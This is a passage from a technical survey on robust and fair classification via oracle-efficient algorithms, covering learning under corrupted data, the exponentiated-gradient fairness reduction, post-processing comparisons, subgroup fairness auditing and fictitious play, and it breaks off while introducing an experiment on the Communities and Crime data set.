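Robust optimisation can also protect a learner from tampered data. Suppose some rule in the lender's class labels every borrower correctly, but an adversary inspects the records and replaces a fraction $\eta$ of them with arbitrary data. The lender wants a rule with low error on the real population.

ERM on the corrupted records can have an error of up to about $2\eta$. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction $\eta$ of these records, so the ERM rule does too. But all of the ERM rule's mistakes could be on genuine records, and it could also be wrong about every genuine record that the adversary removed.

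No deterministic classifier can do better in general. Suppose 20% of borrowers have identical records, two candidate rules disagree only about them, and $\eta=10\%$. The adversary can change the labels of half these borrowers, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. A deterministic classifier may be wrong about all of them and have an error of 20%, but one that tosses a coin for each has an error of 10%.

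*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomised classifiers can always achieve error $\eta+\varepsilon$ if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, but didn't give an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gave an efficient algorithm that uses an ERM oracle and a sample of clean, unlabelled inputs.

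Every hypothesis $c$ is now a scenario in which $c$ is the true rule. The loss of a classifier $h$ in that scenario is its disagreement with $c$, minus an estimate of how much of the data the adversary must have changed if $c$ is true. A rule that would require a lot of tampering therefore matters less. There are too many scenarios to weight individually, so the ERM oracle searches for the difficult ones. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

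1. Form a classifier $h_t$ by taking a majority vote among random draws from the current mixture of hypotheses.
2. Call the oracle on the corrupted and clean inputs, with weights and labels chosen to find a hypothesis on which the classifiers so far have had high losses.
3. Move some of the mixture's weight to that hypothesis.

At the end, it draws one of the $h_t$ at random for each prediction. Blanc showed that the majority vote's average loss over the current mixture is at most about $\varepsilon$. Because a no-regret algorithm chooses the mixtures, the classifiers' average loss in any single scenario is not much higher. One of these scenarios is that of the true rule, where the adversary changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the data, so the final error is at most $\eta+\varepsilon$.

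Klivans and colleagues thus answered the main question that Blanc had left open, but their algorithm is efficient only in the sense that the number of oracle calls is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. It makes $(300/\varepsilon)^4$ calls, or about $1.3\times10^{15}$ for $\varepsilon=0.05$.

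## Fair classification with a few known groups

Minimax fairness lowers the error rate of the worst-off group. A lender may instead want to treat groups alike, for example by approving the same share of applicants from each. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to find the most accurate classifier under such a requirement by repeatedly calling a CSC oracle. The algorithm encodes the groups and the fairness requirement in the costs it passes to the oracle, so the oracle needs no other information about them. The method suits a handful of groups that the lender can list in advance.

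### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Let $X$ be an applicant's record, $G$ the applicant's group, and $Y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay. A classifier $h$ approves the applicant if $h(X)=1$. It satisfies *demographic parity* if it approves the same share of every group:

$$\mathbb E[h(X)\mid G=a]=\mathbb E[h(X)]\quad\text{for every group }a.$$

It satisfies *equalised odds*, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, if this holds separately for people who would repay and people who would default:

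$$\mathbb E[h(X)\mid G=a,\,Y=y]=\mathbb E[h(X)\mid Y=y]\quad\text{for every }a\text{ and }y.$$

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the lender's rule treats them as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 630 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Would default | 300 | 500 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 90 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
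| Approved overall | 72% | 40% |

This rule violates both definitions. A perfect classifier would approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B, so it would satisfy equalised odds but not demographic parity. But a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and approving the same share of group B at random.

No useful rule can satisfy both definitions here. Suppose a rule approves a share $t$ of those who would repay and a share $f$ of those who would default, in each group. It then approves $0.7t+0.3f$ of group A and $0.5t+0.5f$ of group B. These are equal only if $t=f$, so the rule would have to approve borrowers who would default as often as those who would repay.

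### Fairness as linear constraints

Agarwal and colleagues' method handles any definition of fairness that limits weighted sums of conditional averages:

$$\sum_j M_{kj}\,\mu_j(h)\le c_k,\qquad \mu_j(h)=\mathbb E\big[g_j(X,G,Y,h(X))\mid \mathcal E_j\big].$$

Each $g_j$ takes values between 0 and 1, and the event $\mathcal E_j$ must not depend on $h$. For demographic parity, $g_j$ is simply $h(X)$. Write $\mu_a$ for the approval rate in group $a$ and $\mu$ for the overall rate. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the constraints for each group are

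$$\mu_a-\mu\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mu-\mu_a\le\varepsilon .$$

Two groups therefore give four constraints. Equalised odds has twice as many, because each group has a separate pair for each outcome. In the example, $\mu_A-\mu$ is $0.72-0.56=0.16$.

Calibration does not fit this form. It requires that, among people with the same prediction, the same share repay in every group. The average is then over the people $h$ approves, so the event depends on $h$. This matters because the algorithm works with mixtures of classifiers, and a mixture's repayment rate need not be the average of its classifiers' rates. Suppose one rule approves 100 people, of whom 90 repay, and another approves 900, of whom 450 repay. A lender who tosses a coin to choose between the two rules approves 500 people on average, of whom 270 repay. That is a rate of 54%, whereas the average of the two rules' rates is 70%.

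Error rates and approval rates do average in this way. If a randomised classifier $Q$ draws $h$ with probability $Q(h)$, its error is $\sum_h Q(h)\,\mathrm{err}(h)$, and each $\mu_j$ is averaged in the same way. Randomising can also improve accuracy. Suppose everyone in group A has the same record. A deterministic rule must approve all of them or none, and parity forces it to do the same in group B. A randomised rule can approve half of group A at random and the better-qualified half of group B. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example where every deterministic classifier that satisfies parity has error 1/2, while a randomised one has error 3/8.

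### A game between a learner and an auditor

Let $\gamma_k(Q)$ be the left-hand side of constraint $k$, measured on the training data. We want the $Q$ with the lowest training error that satisfies $\gamma_k(Q)\le c_k$ for every $k$. Agarwal and colleagues attach a price $\lambda_k\ge0$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to each constraint and add the resulting fines to the error:

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(Q)-c_k\big).$$

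This defines a zero-sum game. The learner chooses $Q$ to make $L$ small, and an *auditor* tries to make $L$ large by putting large multipliers on violated constraints. The multipliers must sum to at most $\lambda_{\max}$, because without a limit the auditor's payoffs could be arbitrarily large and no regret bound would apply.

The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium by Freund and Schapire's method, with the auditor as the no-regret player. Each constraint has a score $\theta_k$, which starts at 0. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

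1. Set every multiplier to
$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{\max}\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}} .$$
2. Call the CSC oracle to find the classifier $h_t$ that minimises $L(h,\lambda)$.
3. Add $\eta\,(\gamma_k(h_t)-c_k)$ to each $\theta_k$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.
4. Average the classifiers and the multipliers from all rounds so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than $\nu$ by moving away from these averages.

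The output is the uniform mixture of $h_1,\dots,h_T$. The multiplier update, called *exponentiated gradient*, is here the same as Hedge with one option for each constraint. The 1 in the denominator represents an extra option that applies no penalty. At the start, the two multipliers for each group are equal and cancel out, so the first call has no fairness penalty and returns the most accurate classifier. The stopping test in step 4 needs a second oracle call to find the best classifier against the average multipliers.

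### One oracle call

Suppose the two groups are the same size, the current rule approves group A too often, and the constraint $\mu_A-\mu\le\varepsilon$ has a multiplier of 0.4 while the others have multipliers of 0. With $n$ records, approving one more member of group A raises $\mu_A$ by $2/n$ and $\mu$ by $1/n$, so the penalty rises by $0.4/n$. Approving one more member of group B raises only $\mu$, by $1/n$, so the penalty falls by $0.4/n$. One mistake adds $1/n$ to the error. If we count a mistake as 1, each approval adds 0.4 to the penalty in group A and subtracts 0.4 in group B.

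As in the first section, the cheaper decision becomes the label and the difference in cost becomes the weight:

| Past borrower | Cost of refusal | Cost of approval, multiplier 0.4 | Label and weight | Cost of approval, multiplier 1.2 | Label and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.4 | approve, 0.6 | 1.2 | refuse, 0.2 |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.4 | refuse, 1.4 | 2.2 | refuse, 2.2 |
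| B, repaid | 1 | −0.4 | approve, 1.4 | −1.2 | approve, 2.2 |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.6 | refuse, 0.6 | −0.2 | approve, 0.2 |

At 0.4, the labels are still correct, but mistakes that favour group A are penalised more heavily than mistakes that favour group B. At 1.2, the labels of group A's good borrowers and group B's bad borrowers flip, so the oracle receives data that labels everyone in group A a bad borrower and everyone in group B a good one.

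A classifier trained on such data will probably favour group B, and the auditor then lowers the penalty on group A. No single classifier has to satisfy parity, because a mixture of them can. Suppose one round produces the rule in the first table, which approves 72% of group A and 40% of group B, and another produces a rule that approves 50% of group A and 60% of group B. A lender who uses the first rule for 24% of applicants and the second for the rest approves about 55% of each group.

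When the groups differ in size, the changes in cost still cancel out over the whole population. If group A makes up 80% of applicants, raising its cost of approval by 0.1 lowers group B's by 0.4.

### Guarantees

Let $\hat Q$ be the output, and let $v$ be the largest amount by which it exceeds any constraint on the training data (or 0 if it meets them all). If the auditor put the whole of $\lambda_{\max}$ on that constraint, the value of the game would be $\mathrm{err}(\hat Q)+\lambda_{\max}v$. If the learner switched to some $Q$ that meets every constraint, the value would be at most $\mathrm{err}(Q)$, because no fine would be positive. Neither player can gain more than $\nu$ by switching, so

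$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q)+\lambda_{\max}v\le\mathrm{err}(Q)+2\nu .$$

The output's error is therefore at most $2\nu$ above that of the best fair classifier, and no violation exceeds $(1+2\nu)/\lambda_{\max}$.

With $K$ constraints, the algorithm stops after at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2\lambda_{\max}^2\ln(K+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds, where $\rho$ is the most by which any classifier can exceed a constraint. For demographic parity and equalised odds, $\rho$ is at most 2. If the lender wants parity between two groups and sets $\nu=0.05$ and $\lambda_{\max}=20$, the error is within 10 percentage points of the best possible and the violation is at most 5.5 points, but the bound is 4.1 million rounds. As with Hedge, the number of constraints hardly affects the bound, but the auditor must update every multiplier in every round, so exponentially many groups would need a different algorithm.

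An imperfect oracle weakens only the guarantee on accuracy. The stopping test uses the same heuristic, so the lender may accept a needlessly inaccurate classifier without knowing it. The lender can always measure the fairness violation on the training data, because that takes no oracle call.

### Fairness on new applicants

A lender needs a classifier that is accurate and fair for future applicants as well as past ones. For classes of finite VC dimension, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the algorithm's error on new data exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. For a group with $n_a$ records, the violation of demographic parity is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, so the guarantee for a group with 100 records is about ten times looser than for one with 10,000.

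In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show how much data equalised odds can require. They give a simple test that distinguishes a classifier that satisfies equalised odds from one that violates it by at least $\alpha$. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 2% of applicants and $\alpha=0.1$, their bound for 95% confidence is about 517,000 records. They also find that training under a fairness constraint is not the best use of the data, because the violation on new data can grow with the size of the hypothesis class. Their procedure trains a classifier on half of the records, then uses the other half to correct it by randomly changing a few of its predictions, with probabilities that depend only on the prediction and the person's group. After this correction, the bound on the violation no longer depends on the hypothesis class.

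Large neural networks can be much less fair on new data than on their training data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained networks on CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which some combinations of group and label are rare. The violation of equalised odds grew more than ten times as much between training and test data as the error rate did. To reduce this gap, they change the training loss so that the network classifies examples from small subgroups with a larger margin.

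### Experiments, extensions and Fairlearn

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets:

| Data set | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | gender, or gender and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffending | race |
| Law school | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | prestigious occupation | gender |

The oracles were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees from a standard software library. Neither is exact, because both minimise a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. The main baseline was Hardt and colleagues' *post-processing* method, which trains an ordinary classifier and then adjusts its scores separately for each group. For demographic parity, two other baselines changed the training data, one by reweighting examples and the other by relabelling those close to the decision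 boundary.

On test data, the new method matched or beat all the others, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and reweighting often left large disparities. Post-processing removed the disparities but sometimes made more mistakes than the new method at a similar level of fairness. Most methods could reduce disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. The loss was largest on the Dutch census.

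With only two groups, the lender can avoid the game. The changes in cost cancel out, so one number determines them for demographic parity and two determine them for equalised odds. The lender can try a grid of values, call the oracle once for each and choose the classifier with the best trade-off. This *grid search* returns a deterministic classifier. It sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results were very close to those of the full algorithm. Grid search quickly becomes impractical with more groups. Four groups require three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, so a grid with 20 values for each number would need 8,000 calls for demographic parity and 64 million for equalised odds.

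*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extended the approach to scores between 0 and 1, such as an estimated risk of default. Demographic parity then requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which gives one constraint for each of infinitely many thresholds $z$. The algorithm therefore uses a grid of $N$ thresholds, which changes the loss by at most $1/N$. It treats each scoring function as a classifier that predicts whether a person's score reaches $z$. A lender can later apply any threshold on the grid to the scores and still have parity. The paper also covers *bounded group loss*, which limits the average loss in each group. For this, an oracle for ordinary weighted loss minimisation is enough.

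*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) presents a method that allows more than two possible predictions and several definitions of fairness at once. The method requires each prediction to be equally common in every group, so nobody has to decide which outcome is favourable. The paper also proves that the method converges with an oracle that is only approximately correct. In the paper's tests on ten data sets, the method outperformed six others.

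Agarwal and colleagues released their code in Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit. A second toolkit, AIF360, also includes both the full algorithm and grid search, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025). Defrance and colleagues complain that researchers often compare new methods only with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), for instance, still uses the Fairlearn version as a baseline.

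### Removing the randomness

A lender may find it hard to defend a decision that depends on a random draw. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that the same person may get different answers on different days, and that people can exploit this by trying repeatedly. If a mixture approves an applicant with probability 10%, ten independent applications give them about a 65% chance of at least one approval.

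*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a fixed rule can approximate a random one. In one construction, the lender sorts records into many buckets and uses a hash function to give each bucket a threshold between 0 and 1 that looks random. The lender approves an applicant if the mixture's approval probability reaches the threshold for that applicant's bucket. The same record always gets the same decision, and overall approval rates hardly change. With 10,000 equally common buckets and a fine scale of thresholds, the standard deviation of the approval rate is at most about half a percentage point.

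However, two nearly identical applicants can fall into different buckets with unrelated thresholds. Wu and colleagues proved that this construction can treat similar people almost as differently as if it tossed a coin for each of them. Using one random threshold for everybody solves this but makes approval rates unpredictable. If the mixture gives each applicant a 1/2 chance of approval, the fixed rule approves either everyone or no one. Wu and colleagues compromise by using a *locality-sensitive* hash function, which usually puts similar people into the same bucket.

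Another option is to make one more oracle call with the average multipliers fixed and use the single classifier it returns, as *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does. This may reduce accuracy somewhat or violate the constraints slightly. For equalised odds, a good deterministic classifier may not exist. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that randomised predictors can satisfy equalised odds under mild assumptions, whereas deterministic ones can do so only under a specific condition on the data.

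Mixtures also rank people poorly. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), classifiers trained with exponentiated gradient were competitive on accuracy, but their scores were much worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones.

### Fair learning with a convex loss

Logistic regression and similar methods are fast because they minimise a convex loss, but Woodworth and colleagues showed that an optimiser for a convex loss is not enough for fair classification, at least in the worst case. They consider linear rules and the *hinge loss*, a convex substitute for the number of mistakes. The learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the loss of the best linear rule whose yes/no decisions satisfy equalised odds, while violating equalised odds by at most $\alpha$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both below 1/8, this takes exponential time, assuming the hardness of a standard problem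 about random logical formulas. The result holds even if the learner can output something other than a linear rule.

In their proof, Woodworth and colleagues start with a hard agnostic learning problem for halfspaces and make its examples the members of one group. The other group has only two possible records, and they choose the frequencies of these records so that a learner with low overall loss can satisfy equalised odds only by predicting well in the first group. An efficient fair learner could therefore solve the original problem.

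Agarwal and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result because their oracle minimises weighted mistakes, a problem that is NP-hard for halfspaces. If polynomially many calls to a hinge-loss optimiser were enough, the algorithm would run in polynomial time and contradict Woodworth and colleagues' theorem. Software that uses logistic regression as the oracle therefore relies on the data being easier than the worst case.

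Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker definition of fairness that is easy to enforce. It replaces equalised odds with a single equation relating the covariances of the score, the group and the outcome. For linear scores, this is a linear constraint on the weights, so minimising a convex loss subject to it is still a convex problem. The weaker definition is equivalent to equalised odds if the data are jointly Gaussian, but not in general.

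### Comparison with post-processing

The reduction and post-processing can lead to the same decisions. In the example with a multiplier of 0.4, suppose an applicant from group A would repay with probability $r$. The expected cost is $(1-r)+0.4$ for approval and $r$ for refusal, so approval has the lower expected cost if $r$ exceeds 0.7. In group B, the threshold is 0.3. If the classifier can use group membership and the class is rich enough, the oracle just applies one threshold per group to the probability of repayment. A lender who already has accurate estimates of this probability can choose the thresholds directly.

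In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested how well this works in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six data sets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with up to 2.3 million people each. The models covered 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient and grid search from Fairlearn. The fairness criterion was equalised odds.

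Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways. First, researchers usually made it equalise error rates exactly, while other methods could keep more accuracy by leaving some disparity. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted level of disparity. Second, the methods started from different base models, so an apparent advantage might come from a better model. To correct for this, they took every trained model, including the fair ones, and chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy with no fairness constraint, a step they call *unprocessing*. They then picked the most accurate model on each data set and post-processed it to every level of disparity.

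On every data set, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient was among the best of the remaining methods. It took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary gradient-boosted model, which is slow compared with post-processing but far quicker than running the millions of rounds the bound allows. Fairness methods produced the most accurate model on three of the five census data sets, and an ordinary model was the most accurate on the other two. Of those three, a method that removes correlations with race was best on two and grid search on one.

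These results depend on good scores. Woodworth and colleagues give an example where post-processing fails. Suppose half of all borrowers repay, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and one other yes/no attribute matches it for 90%. The most accurate yes/no classifier uses only the group. If the lender keeps only this classifier's predictions and discards the other attribute, post-processing can equalise the odds only by ignoring the predictions, which gives an error of 50%. A classifier that used only the other attribute would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%. Post-processing would find this classifier if the lender had kept an accurate probability for each person instead of a yes/no prediction. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods already produce nearly optimal probabilities for tabular data, but they did not test images or text.

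Post-processing also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs this information only during training, so it is still an option for a lender who cannot ask applicants about their group or is not allowed to use the answer.

Evaluations from 2026 mostly favour post-processing too, though they don't all compare the same methods. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic data generated to protect privacy. Exponentiated gradient consistently reduced disparity, but by less than post-processing or changes to the training data, and grid search had almost no effect. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), post-processing clearly beat a different method that builds fairness into training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* compared exponentiated gradient with a large pretrained model designed for fairness,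 and exponentiated gradient gave the better trade-off for equalised odds when age defined the groups.

Post-processing can also widen the gaps between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version to eight tasks in areas such as lending, criminal justice and healthcare. The gap in approval rates shrank in nine of the 14 cases where it initially exceeded 20 percentage points, but grew in three of the four where it was below 5 points. In the other five large-gap cases, the gap shrank when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds on held-out data. Post-processing doesn't always avoid random decisions either. Fairlearn's method randomises between thresholds to satisfy the constraint, so identical runs gave different predictions until Narla fixed the random seed.

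## Fairness across very many subgroups

Agarwal and colleagues' method needs a list of groups, and a classifier can be fair to every group on the list but very unfair to people who belong to two of them. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are men and half are women, half of each sex are black and half are white, and the lender accepts every black man and white woman but refuses every black woman and white man. It accepts half of the applicants of each sex and each race, so checking by sex and by race separately would show perfect parity. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. They also gave an oracle-efficient algorithm that prevents it even when there are far too many groups to list.

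The problem has come up in court. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) describe *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five black women sued the company over its seniority system. The evidence did not show discrimination against women in general, and the court would not let the five sue on behalf of black women. The judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

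### Group size times disparity

Conjunctions of just 18 yes/no protected attributes can define $3^{18}$ groups, or about 387 million. Demanding fairness for every possible set of people would also make no sense, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a class $\mathcal G$ of groups that simple rules, such as conjunctions or halfspaces, can define from the protected attributes. If $\mathcal G$ has finite VC dimension, a moderate number of records is enough to simultaneously estimate how a classifier treats each group.

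Write $x$ for a person's protected attributes, $X$ for the whole record, and $g(x)=1$ if the person belongs to group $g$. A classifier $h$ satisfies *subgroup fairness* with tolerance $\gamma$ if

$$\Pr[g(x)=1]\cdot\big|\Pr[h(X)=1\mid g(x)=1]-\Pr[h(X)=1]\big|\;\le\;\gamma\quad\text{for every }g\in\mathcal G.$$

The left-hand side is the group's size times its disparity, and we call it the group's *unfairness*. In the example, black men make up a quarter of applicants and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above average, so their unfairness is 0.125.

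The size factor is included because a small group has few records, which makes its acceptance rate hard to estimate. The factor also leaves small groups with little protection. With $\gamma=0.01$, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up 10% of applicants can differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and the lender can treat a group of less than 1% however it likes.

This definition is a version of demographic parity. Kearns and colleagues also give a version for false positive rates. It applies the same formula to people whose true label is 0, and a group's size becomes the share of the whole population who are in the group and have that label. Around the same time, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed multicalibration, a similar requirement for calibration.

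### An unfair group predicts the decisions

A lender can easily check one group by counting, but finding the group with the worst fairness violation among millions is hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search, which they call *auditing*, is essentially the same problem as agnostic learning.

Take a classifier that accepts half of all applicants, and a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of them and has an acceptance rate of $1/2+\beta$. Its unfairness is $u=\alpha\beta$. Now try to predict the classifier's decisions from group membership alone, by guessing "accepted" for members and "refused" for everyone else. Accepted members make up $\alpha/2+u$ of all applicants. The other accepted applicants must then make up $1/2-\alpha/2-u$, which leaves $1/2-\alpha/2+u$ for refused applicants outside the group. The guess is right for accepted members and refused outsiders, so its accuracy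 is

$$\Big(\frac\alpha2+u\Big)+\Big(\frac12-\frac\alpha2+u\Big)=\frac12+2u .$$

For black men in the example, the guess is right 75% of the time, because it is wrong only about white women. If a group's acceptance rate is below average, the opposite guess works equally well. Conversely, if membership in a group predicts the decisions better than a coin toss, the classifier treats that group unfairly.

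To audit a classifier, we can train a second classifier to predict its decisions from the protected attributes. The second classifier need not be very accurate. *Weak agnostic learning* only requires that if some hypothesis in the class beats chance by a certain margin, the learner finds one that beats it by a possibly smaller margin. Conversely, an efficient auditor could do weak agnostic learning. Given a data set in which half the labels are 1, we could present the labels to the auditor as a lender's decisions, and it would return a group whose membership predicts them better than chance.

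Auditing is therefore hard in the worst case. In Feldman and colleagues' hard data sets, a conjunction fits 99% of the records, but unless P = NP, efficient learners cannot reliably find a halfspace that fits even 51%. The labels must be almost evenly split, since otherwise a rule that gives every record the same label would fit 51%. If the labels are a lender's decisions, the conjunction defines a group with unfairness of at least 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, yet no efficient auditor is guaranteed to find any halfspace group with unfairness above 0.01. Kearns and colleagues state similar hardness results for groups defined by conjunctions, halfspaces and polynomial thresholds of bounded degree.

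The equivalence is also useful in practice because it holds for each distribution separately. If boosting, logistic regression or a neural network can learn the decisions on a particular data set, it can also audit them there. Such an auditor needs only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for false positives, the true outcomes, so an outsider could audit a lender without seeing the rest of its data.

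### Best responses for the learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier using the same kind of game between a learner and an auditor as Agarwal and colleagues. The game has two constraints for every group in $\mathcal G$, and the penalties add up to at most $C$. The auditor's best response is to put all of $C$ on the most violated constraint, or to set all penalties to zero if the learner violates none. Both players can find their best responses with a CSC oracle.

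Kearns and colleagues describe the game for false positives. Suppose the lender's classifier now predicts 1 for applicants it considers likely to default, so that a false positive is a good borrower whom it flags by mistake. Let $F$ be the share of good borrowers whom the learner's randomised classifier flags, and let $p_i$ be the probability that it flags good borrower $i$. The auditor looks for the group that maximises

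$$\frac1n\sum_{i\text{ good}} g(x_i)\,(p_i-F).$$

This is a CSC problem in which putting good borrower $i$ into the group has cost $F-p_i$ and leaving them out has cost zero. Defaulters have zero cost either way. If $F=0.2$, a good borrower whom the classifier flags with probability 0.9 gets the label "in the group" with weight 0.7, and one whom it flags with probability 0.1 gets the label "outside" with weight 0.1. A second call with the signs reversed finds the group with the most unusually low rate. Because each person's cost is relative to the average rate, this search also works when the classifier flags very few people, when plain accuracy would be a poor guide.

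The learner's costs depend on the penalties. Let $\lambda_g$ be the penalty on group $g$ for a rate that is too high, minus any penalty for a rate that is too low. Let $q_g$ be the group's share of all good borrowers. In units of $1/n$, flagging a defaulter costs $-1$, and flagging good borrower $i$ costs

$$1+\sum_g\lambda_g\big(\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=1]-q_g\big).$$

Not flagging someone has a cost of 0. Suppose the auditor has put a penalty of 2 on women over 50, who make up 20% of good borrowers. Flagging a good borrower in this group now has a cost of $1+2\times0.8=2.6$, while flagging any other good borrower has a cost of $1-2\times0.2=0.6$. The average cost of flagging a good borrower is still 1. If someone belongs to several penalised groups, the adjustments add up.

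### Millions of rounds

With this many groups, the auditor cannot update a score for every constraint, so Kearns and colleagues swap the roles. The learner runs FTPL, and the auditor gives its best response. The learner's losses have the linear form that FTPL needs, because on a fixed data set of $n$ records a classifier is just a list of $n$ labels, and its cost is a linear function of that list. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

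1. Draw $m$ noise vectors, each with one random number per record. Add each vector to the learner's costs under the total penalties from past rounds, and call the oracle for $\mathcal H$. The $m$ classifiers it returns form the learner's mixture.
2. Call the oracle for $\mathcal G$ in both directions to find the group that this mixture treats most unfairly. If its unfairness exceeds $\gamma$, put the whole penalty $C$ on its constraint.
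3. Add this penalty to the total.

The learner needs many draws per round because the auditor has to respond to the learner's whole mixture, which the noise defines only implicitly. At the end, the algorithm draws $m$ classifiers from randomly chosen rounds and outputs their uniform mixture.

With $C=1/\nu$, the players come within $\nu$ of an equilibrium, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

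$$T=\frac{4\sqrt n\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\nu^4}$$

rounds. The final error is then at most $2\nu$ above that of the best fair mixture, and no group's unfairness exceeds $\gamma$ by more than $\nu(1+2\nu)$. For $n=2{,}000$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this means about 6.6 million rounds. With 18 protected attributes and halfspace groups, each round also takes millions of oracle calls, up to an unspecified constant.

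Even then, the guarantee would be of little use, because it allows unfairness of up to 0.12 above $\gamma$, and the ordinary classifier in Kearns and colleagues' experiment already had a measured unfairness below 0.03. Setting $\nu=0.01$ would give a meaningful guarantee but would take 66 billion rounds.

### Fictitious play

For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues switched to *fictitious play*, which G. W. Brown proposed around 1950. In each round, both players give their best response to the average of the opponent's past plays. The learner makes one oracle call per round, the auditor makes one for each direction, and the method adds no noise.

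In effect, both players follow the leader. This can do badly against an adversary, as the example of the commuter with the bridge and the tunnel showed. But Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players of a zero-sum game follow the leader, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Her proof gives only a very slow rate. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the *gap*, which is the total amount they could gain by switching strategies, shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds. With ten actions each, halving the gap could take 262,144 times as many rounds.

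Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for no-regret algorithms. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both start with rock and break ties in the same fixed order play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After $t$ rounds they have switched about $\sqrt t$ times. Each switch adds at most one point to the total score of the best action, so the average gap is of order $\sqrt t/t = t^{-1/2}$, which matches the conjectured rate.

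The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a game in which each player names one of $n$ numbers and the first player wins a point if they match. The gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$, but only if an adversary breaks every tie between equally good actions. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed this condition with a game of ten actions per player that has no ties after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others, and the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

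In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then constructed, for every whole number $k\ge2$, a game in which fictitious play converges at rate $t^{-1/k}$. They had help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and proved the result in the proof-checking language Lean. For $k=8$, each player has 76 actions, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. So no single polynomial rate holds for all games. These games are artificial, though, and fictitious play may still converge quickly in the fairness game.

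### Communities and Crime

Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a data set of 1,994 US communities with 122 features each. The task is to predict whether a community's rate of violent crime is among the highest 30%, so a classifier that always predicts low crime has an error of 0.30. They treated 18 attributes as protected, most related to race, such as the shares of different racial groups in the population and in the police force. The groups were all the halfspaces over these attributes.

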